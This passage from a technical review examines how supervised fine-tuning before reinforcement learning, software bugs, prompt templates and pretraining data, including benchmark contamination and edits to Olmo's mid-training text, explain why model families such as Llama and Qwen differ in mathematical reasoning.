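Pass@12 needs adjusting when there are few possible answers. In another task, the model judged whether a patient was eligible for a clinical trial, excluded from it or irrelevant to it. With three options, guessing at random gives a pass@12 of 99%, so a question counted as solved only if the model consistently got it right. On that measure, the model solved 42% of the excluded cases, 3% of the irrelevant ones and none of the eligible ones. With RL alone, it barely learned to recognise irrelevant cases, as the low score suggested, but it learned to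 recognise eligible ones well despite the score of zero. A low score therefore suggests that RL may fail, but doesn't prove that it will.

The warm-up did not always improve accuracy. For predicting heart attacks, RL alone reached 68.2% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases), compared with 67.4% for SFT followed by RL. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the small number of positive cases in the SFT data, although a gap this small may be noise. But in all four diagnosis tasks, the models trained only with RL wrote much shorter reasoning, and GPT-4o preferred the reasoning of the models that had SFT first.

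Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) had a similar difficulty in *G1* with graph theory, the mathematics of networks. Their model had to solve 50 kinds of problem, from counting a network's nodes to matching up two networks with the same structure. On the hardest kinds, its sampled answers were often all wrong. The researchers had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct write solutions, kept about 4,500 that a program had verified, and fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct model on them before RL. Fine-tuning followed by RL scored 59.8% on average, compared with 50.1% for RL alone, and the relative gain was larger on harder problems.

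The model's GSM8K score fell from 82.0% to 75.4% after SFT on the graph solutions, then recovered to 79.3% after RL on graph problems. The 7-billion-parameter version ended slightly above its starting score.

RL also favored problems that were already easy. The trained 3-billion-parameter model scored 94.9% on the easiest group of graph problems but 7.6% on the hardest. A version fine-tuned on answers without reasoning scored 14.4% on the hardest group. When Guo and colleagues ran RL on only the two hardest groups, the score on the hardest rose to 17.4%. Easy questions give a model more correct answers to reinforce, but they can take up most of the training.

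### Warm-ups with a model's own traces

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, tried a warm-up without a stronger teacher. They ran RL on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for each of eight kinds of puzzle and collected short reasoning traces from the results. They then fine-tuned the original model on those traces and ran RL again. This gave modest gains over RL alone on nearly all the puzzles. Traces with wrong answers also helped on some of them. However, the method needs a successful RL run to produce the traces.

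Reinforcement learning without a warm-up failed on Sudoku, where the model never produced a correct solution. The model could earn a reward of 0.1 for putting its reasoning and answer inside the right tags and another 0.9 for a correct answer. Its reward stuck at 0.1, which suggests that it learned to use the tags but learned nothing about Sudoku.

Cai and colleagues then used a search program to generate Sudoku traces with a set number of wrong turns, each followed by a return to the last good position. After SFT on these traces and then RL, the model solved 14.4% of puzzles when the traces had no wrong turns and 28.9% when they had five. On Countdown, a number game, one wrong turn worked best. The model solved 69.7% of those puzzles, compared with 38.9% for none and 32.4% for three. The researchers conclude that harder puzzles need more backtracking in the SFT traces. The Sudoku evidence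 is shaky, since the same model scored 0.0% after training on traces with one wrong turn or ten.

The reasoning also had to match the question. When each puzzle was paired with the trace for a different puzzle, RL recovered almost nothing, even though the traces were as well formed as before. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' result for mismatched steps.

Like Guo and colleagues, Cai and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, which already answer questions. A base model might benefit more from a warm-up, since it may have to learn to answer questions as well as solve the puzzle.

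### Both routes on the same base models

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, prepared two base models for RL in two ways. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on responses with simulated reasoning that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for 6,000 requests. They gave the other copy only a fixed introduction that described a conversation between a user and an assistant. They then trained both versions with RL on about 7,500 real user requests.

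| Mean score on seven tests | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with the prompt | 1.4 | 10.6 |
| Prompt, then RL | 28.7 | 36.4 |
| SFT only | 31.2 | 33.0 |
| SFT, then RL | 42.1 | 40.2 |

SFT followed by RL scored higher than prompting followed by RL for both models, by 13 points for Llama but only 4 for Qwen. For Llama, SFT alone also beat prompting followed by RL. The tests cover chat, creative writing, instruction following and general knowledge, and most measure something quite different from solving mathematics problems.

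A lack of rewards cannot easily explain this gap. Bhaskar and colleagues used a second model to score every reply, so one bad reply could still score higher than another, which gave RL something to learn from at the start. The SFT examples probably helped by showing Llama what a good answer looks like, which it would otherwise have had to discover by trial and error. A longer RL run might have narrowed the gap.

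### Software bugs in the comparisons

In 2025, several groups reported that mixing SFT and RL in one stage worked better than the usual sequence of SFT followed by RL. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of that advantage to two bugs in widely used training software. The bugs made the SFT models look worse than they should have.

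The larger bug was in DeepSpeed, a program for training large models. When a batch of examples is too large for a processor's memory, DeepSpeed splits it into parts, calculates the weight changes for each part and adds them up. In one memory-saving setting, it passed on only the changes from the first part, so the rest of the batch had no effect on the model.

The other bug affected how the software averaged the loss. Suppose one part of a batch has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.2 and another has 9,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.6. The true average is 0.56, but the software would average the two averages and get 0.4, giving each token in the short part five times its correct weight.

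On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the mean score after SFT was 48.3% with both bugs and 54.0% without them. Fixing only the DeepSpeed bug raised it to 53.4%. A separate training program without either bug reached 53.8%, which is good evidence that the fixes were correct. One of the competing groups had also trained its SFT baseline with a learning rate ten times lower and a batch twice as large. Using those settings lowered the score by 5.5 points, almost as much as the two bugs together.

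Limozin and colleagues then compared the corrected sequence with five mixed methods. All of them used the same 46,000 mathematics questions, with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1.

| Training (mean accuracy on mathematics tests, %) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| Best mixed method | 53.2 | 21.5 |

The Llama result fits the GRPO formula. After SFT, Llama earned about 60% of the possible reward at the start of RL, while the two mixed methods the researchers reran started near zero and never passed 30%. Limozin and colleagues say SFT supplied mathematical knowledge Llama lacked, but their experiment does not distinguish new knowledge from better access to what Llama already knew.

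The prompt may account for part of the 22-point gap, because Llama's best mixed score comes from another group's paper, which used a simpler template. Earlier groups had simplified the template because Llama could not follow the full one. After correct SFT it could, so SFT can remove the need for the simple prompts that Zeng and colleagues chose. On three tests of science and general knowledge, one mixed method still beat the corrected sequence, by 62.5% to 59.9%.

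The study also has no run with RL alone from the base model, so it does not directly test whether SFT should come first. As a rough comparison, Llama-3.1-8B scored 23.0% on MATH-500 after RL alone in Zeng and colleagues' study and 78.6% after SFT and RL in this one. The second run used far more data and a strong teacher's traces, so the gap overstates what SFT adds by itself, but easy questions and a simple prompt seem unlikely to close it.

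The two studies probably reach different conclusions about SFT because they used different kinds of solutions for it. Long traces leave a model with plenty of exploration for RL to refine. After SFT, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote about 5,000 tokens per reply during training, and RL cut that to about 3,700 while raising accuracy. Zeng and colleagues' short solutions left little exploration for RL to work on. Software is a less likely explanation. Zeng and colleagues ran their general instruction tuning in LLaMA-Factory, which had the averaging bug, but that bug lowered scores by less than a point in tests by Limozin and colleagues. It is unclear whether Zeng and colleagues' settings also triggered the larger bug.

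### When to stop fine-tuning

After good SFT, RL can produce much of its gain in few steps. With a higher learning rate, Limozin and colleagues got 55.6% from Qwen2.5-Math-7B after 50 steps of RL, which achieved about 70% of the gain from 500 steps. The whole sequence, including SFT, then took 3.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> arithmetic operations, roughly half as many as the less compute-intensive of the two mixed methods they reran.

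How much SFT to do first is less settled. Yu and colleagues cite Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) and Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026), who found that checkpoints from early in SFT are better starting points for RL than later ones. Ren and colleagues found that SFT needs many passes through the data, but they measured accuracy straight after SFT. Extra passes may raise a model's accuracy while making its answers less varied, which leaves fewer different answers for RL to reinforce.

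The early checkpoint still has to come after the initial dip that Ren and colleagues found, because RL would take a lot of compute while the model's replies are long and often wrong. Stopping early also does not prevent harm from unsuitable data, since 20 steps of general instruction tuning were enough to lower Mistral-Small-24B's results.

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2026) propose choosing the checkpoint by validation loss or by pass@k with a large *k*, because single-answer accuracy can be misleading. Pass@k suits GRPO better, since it measures whether any of the *k* sampled answers is correct. But GRPO also needs some wrong answers, which pass@k does not detect, so a developer should also check that the model isn't already solving most of the training questions every time.

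## Why model families respond differently

A method that works on one model family often fails on another. A two-token opening nearly doubled Olmo's score on MATH-500 but had no effect on Llama's. Qwen2.5 models do best when given only the question, but DeepSeek-V3-Base drifts into other text with that prompt. Fine-tuning on one teacher's traces instead of another's raised scores by about five points for three Qwen models and by 21 for Llama. Researchers usually attribute such differences to pretraining data. That is plausible, but families also differ in other ways, and only a few experiments have changed the pretraining data while holding the rest fixed.

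### How far apart the families start

Zeng and colleagues tested ten base models on the same problems before and after similar RL training, which allows an unusually direct comparison between them.

| Base model (accuracy, %) | GSM8K, untrained | GSM8K, after RL | MATH-500, untrained | MATH-500, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 21.2 | 75.0 | 4.2 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7 | 79.2 | 13.6 | 23.0 |
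| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 28.4 | 78.5 | 19.4 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.2 | 91.7 | 64.6 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.7 | 49.5 | 15.8 | 34.4 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 78.6 | 92.0 | 43.6 | 70.6 |

Size does not explain the differences. Qwen2.5-0.5B has a sixteenth of Llama-3.1-8B's parameters, yet it nearly matches Llama on GSM8K and slightly beats it on the harder MATH-500 both before and after RL.

The gap between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B seems to have two parts, only one of which RL reduced. On GSM8K, RL shrank the gap from 48.5 points to 12.5. A run on about 8,000 questions can hardly teach a model much arithmetic, so Llama could probably already solve most of these problems but seldom wrote out its solutions in a usable form. On MATH-500, the gap grew from 51 points to 55. RL on this scale did not teach Llama the skills it needs for competition problems, or elicit them if it already had them.

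A poorly suited prompt template distorts a model's score before training. Zeng and colleagues gave several weaker models a simpler prompt, but their set-up clearly did not suit every model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics specialist, scored 65.5% on GSM8K before RL, 23 points below the general Qwen2.5-7B, and 90.2% afterwards. Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH-500 has ranged from 0.5%, with the prompt that Wang and colleagues used for Olmo, to 32%, in the steering experiment of Venhoff and colleagues. It scored 13.6% in the table and 18.7% with four worked examples. Even the highest of these scores is half of what Qwen2.5-7B achieved with one ordinary prompt, so a better prompt would narrow the gap but not close it.

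Models in the same family can also respond differently to RL. Mistral-7B responds badly, but Mistral-Small-24B, which came out more than a year later and is over three times as large, roughly matches Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K after RL.

### Checking and backtracking

Model families may respond differently partly because some check their work or drop failing approaches more often than others before any reasoning training. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for such behaviours in replies to olympiad problems. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B showed them often from the start, and RL barely changed the rates. Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Mistral-Small-24B started with low rates, and RL made checking and the listing of cases three to four times as common. Mistral-7B's rates started low and stayed low. Its replies grew longer during RL, but many were gibberish in a mixture of languages. The researchers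 attribute Qwen2.5's high initial rates to the large amount of synthetic text in its pretraining.

Liu and colleagues examined replies to 500 competition questions and found self-reflection in nearly every base model they tested, not only Qwen. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which rarely answers a bare question, wrote a fair number of self-reflective passages when given a suitable template. In one reply about Pascal's triangle, it broke off with "Wait, I'm overthinking" and started again. How often a model family checks its work evidently depends on the template and the questions. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the RL-trained successor, replies with more self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

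Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tried to give one model family the other's behaviors. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with the same RL on the number game Countdown. Both began with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's replies became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%, compared with about 30% for Llama.

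They then had GPT-4o-mini label four behaviours in the untrained models' replies:

- **Verification** is checking an intermediate result.
- **Backtracking** is abandoning an approach that has failed.
- **Subgoal setting** is choosing an intermediate number to aim for.
- **Backward chaining** is working from the target, such as looking for a way to make 8 when the target is 24 and one of the numbers is 3.

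Qwen2.5-3B showed all four behaviors more often than Llama-3.2-3B, and more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which is over 20 times its size. Even the 70B model hardly ever backtracked, and RL can't reward backtracking in a model that never does it.

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the missing behaviours limited Llama's performance by first fine-tuning it on Countdown attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed chosen behaviours, which they call priming. After the same RL, the primed Llama matched Qwen. Attempts that ended in wrong answers worked as well for this as correct ones. Priming with an empty chain of thought, or with one full of placeholder tokens, left Llama at about 30% to 35%, so extra length alone did not help. Empty chains harmed Qwen, which stopped using the behaviours it had started with.

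The controls rule out correct answers and extra length as the cause. But every priming set that showed real reasoning also showed backtracking, so Llama may have needed only worked Countdown attempts, with or without backtracking. Countdown also requires almost no mathematical knowledge, so it tests search habits well but is a poor guide to performance on competition problems.

In their last experiment, Gandhi and colleagues used a large Qwen model to find passages with these behaviours in OpenWebMath, a public collection of mathematical web pages, and continued Llama's pretraining on a selection rich in them. The selection was modest in size and did not teach the game, yet Llama's improvement on the game under RL then matched Qwen's.

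### Test questions in the pretraining data

A model family can also score well because its pretraining text included the test questions. MATH-500 comes from a collection that has been public since 2021, and many websites publish its questions with full solutions.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for signs of this by giving base models the first part of a test question and letting them continue. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed a MATH-500 question exactly, about whether 2 to the power 24 is a perfect *n*th power, and then solved it correctly. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question, about divisors. The table gives the share of questions each model completed word for word after seeing 60% of the text.

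| Test (exact completions, %) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC, an easier contest than AIME | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 edition | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two tests at the bottom appeared after Alibaba released Qwen2.5, and no model could complete their questions. The sharp break between old and new tests is strong evidence that Qwen2.5's pretraining text included many of the old questions. Guessing explains few of the completions at this cut-off, but when the researchers showed 80% of each question, all three models could complete 4% or 5% of LiveMathBench, presumably because some endings are easy to guess.

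Wu and colleagues also counted how often the continuation contained the right answer. Given 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer 53.6% of the time and Llama 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, the figures were 2.0% and 1.0%. The 53.6% shows that Qwen could recover the problem, the answer or both from a fragment, which mathematical skill alone would not allow on an unfamiliar question. It does not measure how many answers the model had memorised, because a model that can recite a question may still work out the answer.

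It is harder to tell how much this inflates Qwen's scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed two and a half times as many MATH-500 questions as Qwen2.5-7B, but in Zeng and colleagues' tests its accuracy was 63.6%, against 64.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. If recall drove most of the score, the mathematics model should have been well ahead, unless a poor template lowered its accuracy. The audit also left out GSM8K, where the untrained families differ most.

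Qwen2.5 also outperforms Llama on problems it cannot have seen. Wu and colleagues report that it scored higher on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench. They also built a test, RandomCalculation, from randomly generated arithmetic expressions that take 1 to 20 steps to evaluate. After RL on these expressions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B exceeded the best score it had reached in 16 attempts before training, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not. The comparison isn't exact because only the Llama model was instruction-tuned, but Wu and colleagues conclude that Qwen2.5 is stronger at math. Contamination therefore probably exaggerates a real difference between the model families.

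Wu and colleagues also used RandomCalculation to explain why RL with random rewards noticeably raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score but lowers Llama's. Random rewards gave Qwen no reliable gain on RandomCalculation, so they infer that the MATH-500 gain came only from recalling stored answers, not from Qwen's mathematical strength. This inference is premature, because the two tests differ in more than whether Qwen could have seen the answers in training. RandomCalculation answers are long decimals such as 8586.00036544592, and the problems involve no algebra or geometry. Also, much of the MATH-500 gain came from Qwen recovering, inside a chat template, the accuracy it already had when given the question alone.

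The audit also affects how to interpret prompting results. When a new prompt or opening raises a Qwen model's score on MATH-500, some of the extra answers may be recalled solutions. Wu and colleagues report similar signs of memorisation in Qwen3. Comparisons between families are safer on problems newer than all the models compared.

### Editing Olmo's training data

Olmo allows a much more direct test of the data explanation, because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training text, the intermediate checkpoints and the recipe. Wang and colleagues used these to rerun mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected text, after changing a few words in that text. Every run started from the same checkpoint and used the same 10 billion tokens in the same order.

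In the original mix, "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces. The researchers made one copy in which they replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. In a second copy, they kept this change and also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," at the start of paragraphs in a set of short question-and-answer documents, so that "Okay" introduced questions instead of reasoning. After each run, they fixed the opening of the model's replies and measured accuracy.

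| Opening after a paragraph break (Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500, %) | Original data | "Chicken" replaces "okay" | "Okay" also replaces "Question:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None fixed | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| "Okay" | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| "Chicken" | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |
| "Hmm" | 30.4 | 37.5 | 40.2 |
| "Alright" | 30.9 | 37.8 | 40.1 |

On the original data, replies forced to begin with "Chicken" usually continued with "Little" or the start of "McNuggets". Asked to factor an expression, the model invented a problem about boxes of chicken nuggets. After the first edit, it continued with a comma and "let's see", then solved the problem. Accuracy with the "Chicken" opening rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. The edited model still treated chicken as a bird or a food in ordinary sentences.

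"Okay" kept working after the researchers removed it from mid-training, but this doesn't contradict their account. The word already helped at the end of pretraining, when the model's most likely continuation was "Okay, so I'm not sure". People think aloud this way all over the web, and removing the word from mid-training could not undo what the model had learned from them earlier.

The copy with "Okay" before questions serves as the missing control. Replies that began with "Okay" turned into new questions, and accuracy fell to 0.2%. Accuracy with the other three openings stayed at about 40%, so the edit had changed only what the model wrote after "Okay", not its ability to reason.

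Two results complicate the account. "Hmm" opens just 13 of the 148,607 traces, yet it worked as well as "Okay", which opens more than 120,000. The model must be generalising from words that people use in similar ways, so counting openings in a dataset will not reliably predict which ones work. The edits also raised the score without a fixed opening from 13.8% to 23.3% and then 26.7%. The model then began more replies with a solution, but Wang and colleagues do not claim to know why accuracy rose. Small wording changes in the last stage of pretraining can evidently move a base model's ordinary score by ten points or more.

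Repeating the first edit on the full 100 billion tokens that the released Olmo-3-7B received gave 76.9% accuracy with "Chicken", compared with 18.2% for the unedited checkpoint. Accuracy with "Okay" was about 75% for both. The effect is therefore not specific to the shorter run.

The researchers found the same effect in another model family, using Hugging Face's open model SmolLM3-3B. Reasoning traces make up only 0.55% of the text in its last stage of pretraining. Changing fewer than 1,500 openings among 1.7 million documents raised accuracy after "Chicken" from 1.1% to 11.7%, compared with 19.0% for "Okay". When the researchers increased the traces to 10% of the text, accuracy after "Chicken" rose from 1.4% to 25.8%, matching "Okay". Putting "Okay" before questions again sharply reduced accuracy, this time to about 2%.

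In SmolLM3's traces, "Okay" follows a special marker that opens the model's thinking. After the edit that turned "Okay" into a label for questions, the word still gave 25.0% after that marker, but 2.4% after an ordinary paragraph break. A model can learn several meanings for one opening, and the text just before it determines which one applies. This may partly explain why the same words help in one template and fail in another.

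### An instruction that means nothing

In one edit, Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", a children's game, throughout the 10-billion-token mix. They then began the prompt with either "Think step by step" or "Think duck duck goose" and let the model generate its own opening.

| Accuracy of Olmo-3-7B, % | Original data, "step by step" | Original data, "duck duck goose" | Edited data, "step by step" | Edited data, "duck duck goose" |
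|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 12.2 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 16.5 |
| GSM8K | 9.5 | 4.2 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| HumanEval | 23.0 | 17.9 | 22.9 | 24.2 |

After the edit, the meaningless instruction worked about as well as the usual one. The usual phrase kept its effect, presumably because it had appeared many times in the training data before mid-training. At least in this base model, "step by step" seems to work largely because worked solutions often follow it in the training text, and its meaning may matter little.

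The scores are very low, though. The model trained on the original data solved 12.2% of MATH-500 when told to think step by step and 31.9% when its reply had to begin with "Okay". On AIME, accuracy stayed near zero with both instructions. These models had a tenth of the usual mid-training, so the experiment is good evidence about where an instruction gets its effect, but not evidence that any instruction is enough for hard problems. It also used a base model, and instruction tuning may teach a model to respond to the meaning of a request.

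These edits suggest why a phrase works for one model family and not another. If a phrase works because of the text that follows it in pretraining, its effect depends on each developer's pretraining mixture. Liu and colleagues' guess that Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on questions followed directly by answers fits this account. But the edits changed only which words lead to reasoning, not how well the model reasons once it has started, and reasoning quality accounts for much of the difference between Llama and Qwen.

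### More mathematics for Llama

Several groups have tried to improve Llama by continuing its pretraining on mathematical text. Liu and colleagues compared Llama-3.2-3B with two such versions. The first was trained further on FineMath, a public collection of mathematical web pages. The second was trained on FineMath and then on NuminaMath questions joined directly to their solutions, to imitate how they suspected Qwen2.5 had been trained. RL barely improved the original Llama but improved the other two much more.

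In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough experiments of this kind. They first applied the same RL training to Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. Qwen's correct replies grew steadily longer, and its scores rose on both easy and hard problems. Llama's replies began to open with an answer box, before any reasoning, and then repeated themselves until they reached the 4,096-token limit. Its scores rose only slightly, and on GSM8K they fell.

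The team then trained copies of Llama-3.2-3B on different mixes of 20 billion tokens each and put every copy through RL. Which mathematical text they used mattered a great deal:

- **MegaMath-Web-Pro**, a collection of mathematical web pages, gave a large gain after RL.
- **FineMath-4plus**, a selection from FineMath, gave only a marginal one. The model still began with an answer box and ended in repetition.
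- **Short solutions**, as a tenth of the mix, added nothing after RL to what the web pages alone had given.
- **Long reasoning traces**, as a tenth of the mix, added a significant gain but made RL unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy and very long replies.
- **Instruction-following examples**, at 1% of the mix, made the short solutions useful after RL. They also improved results with the long traces, but did not prevent the decline in accuracy or the very long replies.

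The OctoThinker team describes the successful web pages as high quality. To build its own larger collection, which performed about as well, the team had a Llama model grade sample pages from 0 to 5 by how useful they were for studying mathematics, trained a small classifier on the grades to find other useful pages, and used a language model to rewrite the messy ones. "Quality" here combines relevance, clear teaching and tidy text, and the experiments do not separate their effects.

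FineMath helped Liu and colleagues' Llama a good deal but barely helped the OctoThinker team's. The two groups' FineMath collections were not identical, but the RL prompt may be the larger difference. Liu and colleagues used the conversational R1 template. The OctoThinker team made these comparisons with a bare "Question" and "Answer" layout, and later found that a conversational template made RL on its Llama models more stable. Some of the apparent difference in data quality could therefore come from how well each template suited the model.

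The team's final recipe used 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web pages, followed by 20 billion tokens that included more worked solutions. They made three versions of that last stage, with long solutions, short ones or both. The table shows results for the version with both, tested before any RL and with worked examples in the prompt.

| Model (accuracy, %) | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, after 200B tokens | GSM8K, after 220B | MATH-500, original | MATH-500, after 200B tokens | MATH-500, after 220B |
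|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7 | 30.9 | 42.4 | 4.6 | 17.4 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.5 | 56.0 | 64.4 | 7.4 | 22.4 | 30.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1 | 71.3 | 77.4 | 20.8 | 34.4 | 42.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the 200 billion tokens of mainly web text. That is a small addition for so large a change, since pretraining runs use trillions of tokens. Scores on a competition set that the models attempted without examples hardly changed, staying between 0% and 10%.

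The 3-billion-parameter model that had seen long solutions scored below the other two versions on GSM8K before RL, but performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B afterwards. In an earlier run, models trained on 70 billion and 100 billion tokens of mathematical text scored similarly before RL, but the one trained on 100 billion did better afterwards. A base model's test score therefore doesn't fully measure how well pretraining has prepared it to learn from RL.

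### How much of the gap the data explains

The extra 220 billion tokens closed roughly half of Llama-3.1-8B's gap to Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, raising its score from 20.8% to 42.6%, compared with the 64.6% Qwen scored in Zeng and colleagues' tests. On GSM8K, they closed roughly two-thirds of the gap, raising Llama's score from 55.1% to 77.4%, compared with Qwen's 88.2%. For the 3-billion-parameter models, more pretraining followed by RL closed the gap entirely.

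The estimate could be too high or too low, partly because the two groups used different prompts. Qwen's MATH-500 score probably includes some memorised questions, which would make the real gap smaller than it looks. But the OctoThinker team took some of the solutions for its last stage from collections built around problems like those in GSM8K and MATH, after finding that solutions closer to the test problems gave better results. Some of Llama's gain may therefore not extend to other kinds of mathematics.

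Performance also varies within a single model family when the architecture stays the same. Yandex's model became much better at programming problems during its last stage of pretraining. Ye and colleagues trained two Qwen generations on the same 817 examples, and the newer one did far better on AIME. Architecture therefore cannot explain either gap, although instruction tuning may account for part of the second.

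Data is therefore probably the main reason why Llama and Qwen2.5 respond so differently to the same prompt or the same RL. This is an inference from what happens to Llama when it is trained on more mathematics, and it does not establish what made Qwen2.5 strong, because a different cause could produce the same result. Alibaba has not published Qwen2.5's pretraining mixture, so outsiders rely on indirect evidence: the model's completion of test questions, its better performance on bare questions, and Alibaba's account of using question-and-answer data to pretrain its mathematics models. None of these studies trained Llama and Qwen architectures from scratch on the same mixture, or removed the synthetic text from Qwen's pretraining.

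The experiments also don't establish which property of the data matters most. Adding MegaMath pages to Llama's training data changed the amount of mathematics, the clarity of the text and the share rewritten by a language model, all at once. Gandhi and colleagues selected pages for reasoning habits such as checking and backtracking, but those pages may also contain better mathematics. The edits to Olmo's data more cleanly isolate a single cause, the link between a word and a style of answer.

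Mistral is the least understood of the families. Mistral-7B gained little on competition problems from RL or a handful of worked solutions, and no experiment in this group trained it on more mathematical text. Its failures could come from its training data, its age, or prompts that didn't suit it.
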